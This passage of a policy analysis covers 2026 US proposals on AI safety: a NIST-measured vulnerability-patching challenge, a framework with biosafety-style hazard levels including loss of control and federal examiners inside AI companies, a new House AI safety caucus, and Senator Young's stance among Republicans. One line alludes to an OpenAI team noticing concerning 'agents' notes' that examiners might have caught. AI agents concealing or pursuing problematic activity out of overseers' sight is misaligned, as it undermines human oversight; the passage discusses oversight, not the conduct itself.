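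To get this started, they proposed a national "grand challenge" that would bring together companies, agencies, laboratories and researchers to find and fix flaws in important software. It would build on Operation Patchlight, a proposal from the think tank Institute for Progress. Participants would have to show that AI can shorten the time between discovering a critical flaw and effectively protecting against it. NIST would measure their speed and reliability.

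This is a good measure because a contest that only counted flaws would reward the part of the job AI already does well and leave hospitals with a longer list of repairs. The senators did not say what the challenge would cost, but they asked the task force for a plan that assigned responsibilities, set milestones and identified the money and legal powers needed. Young had asked for discussions without specifying what they should produce.

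### A hazard scale for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* appeared on the Washington Sun's website in November without an author's name. It proposes three steps for treating AI more like nuclear material and dangerous germs.

NIST, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would first agree on a scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The scale would be modeled on biosafety levels, which specify how a laboratory must handle a particular germ. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

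Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and buildings, and check the models' safeguards during development. Examiners already work this way at large banks and nuclear plants. The AI examiners would deal only with national security and stay out of business decisions and arguments over what a chatbot may say.

The last part covers AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Suppliers would have to test it independently and disclose known risks. Companies that knowingly hid serious dangers could face penalties and lawsuits, because the framework would close a gap that can let AI companies use legal protections for makers of ordinary weapons.

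The examiners are the best idea here. One OpenAI team had noticed the agents' notes in May. An examiner in the building might have heard about them and asked what they meant, while an auditor who visits once a year probably would not have. But examiners can be too slow or too polite. Federal supervisors knew about serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 and did not act forcefully enough.

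The scale would be harder to get right, because a germ stays about as dangerous from year to year, while a model can become much better at hacking when someone gives it new tools or more computing time. Kratsios admitted in 2025 that the science of testing models was not advanced enough, so six months looks too short.

### The House AI safety caucus

On 19 November, the day of the SAFE AI Act outline, Beyer and Moran joined George Whitesides, a California Democrat, to launch the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is a voluntary group of members with no power to pass bills or issue subpoenas. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) says the caucus will support bipartisan safety bills, bring in outside experts to advise members, and gather developers, technical experts and officials to brief Congress after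 a serious AI incident.

These briefings resemble the discussions Young wanted, but they would take place in Congress and only after something had gone wrong. Congress can organize them without waiting for Rubio.

Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, and counting the three co-chairs adds one more, Moran. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considered seven notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. They are still a small share of the more than 200 Republicans in the House. The seven include Obernolte and Maloy, and three of the seven are from Utah. No member from Indiana was on the list.

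### Where Young stood among Republicans

The Republicans who wanted binding rules included Obernolte, Franklin, Maloy and Moran in the House, and Hawley in the Senate. Thune and Cruz were negotiating a bill that might have let the government block a model. Banks had asked in May when companies should have to hand over information, which put him closer to this group than Young was.

Johnson and Vance preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was about to retire, took the danger more seriously and rejected Trump's description of it as a hoax. He wanted the industry to start with something like the Manhattan Project and write its own rules, with penalties for companies that broke them. Congress could then put some of those rules into law.

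Trump came closest to opposing both kinds of measure. In mid-September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, but two weeks later he was promoting the companies' voluntary accord, so he had accepted some self-policing. Other Republicans were in no hurry. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect a vote, and several senators told Roll Call that their party's policy lunch on 15 September had not discussed AI regulation in any depth.

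Young's position was closest to Tillis's. He thought the danger was real, wanted the government to understand it better, and left companies free to decline. He went further than Johnson by asking for a permanent federal testing center, but its standards would be voluntary.

Young had not publicly joined any of the main bills. As a senator he can't cosponsor a House bill, though he could introduce a Senate version. He was not among the senators named as leading the Thune–Klobuchar or Hawley–Blumenthal efforts. Obernolte and Trahan liked his idea for CAISI enough to borrow his text, but that doesn't show that he supported their audits.

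Cantwell might be the colleague most likely to change Young's mind. At a summer hearing she thanked a colleague from Indiana, almost certainly Young, for working with her on the first federal role in AI policy and for calling it a matter of national security (Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026)). But by then she opposed a "light-touch" approach, Young's term for his own. Both sit on the Commerce Committee, so if Cruz ever brings his bill to a vote there, Young will have to decide whether he wants rules that companies must follow.
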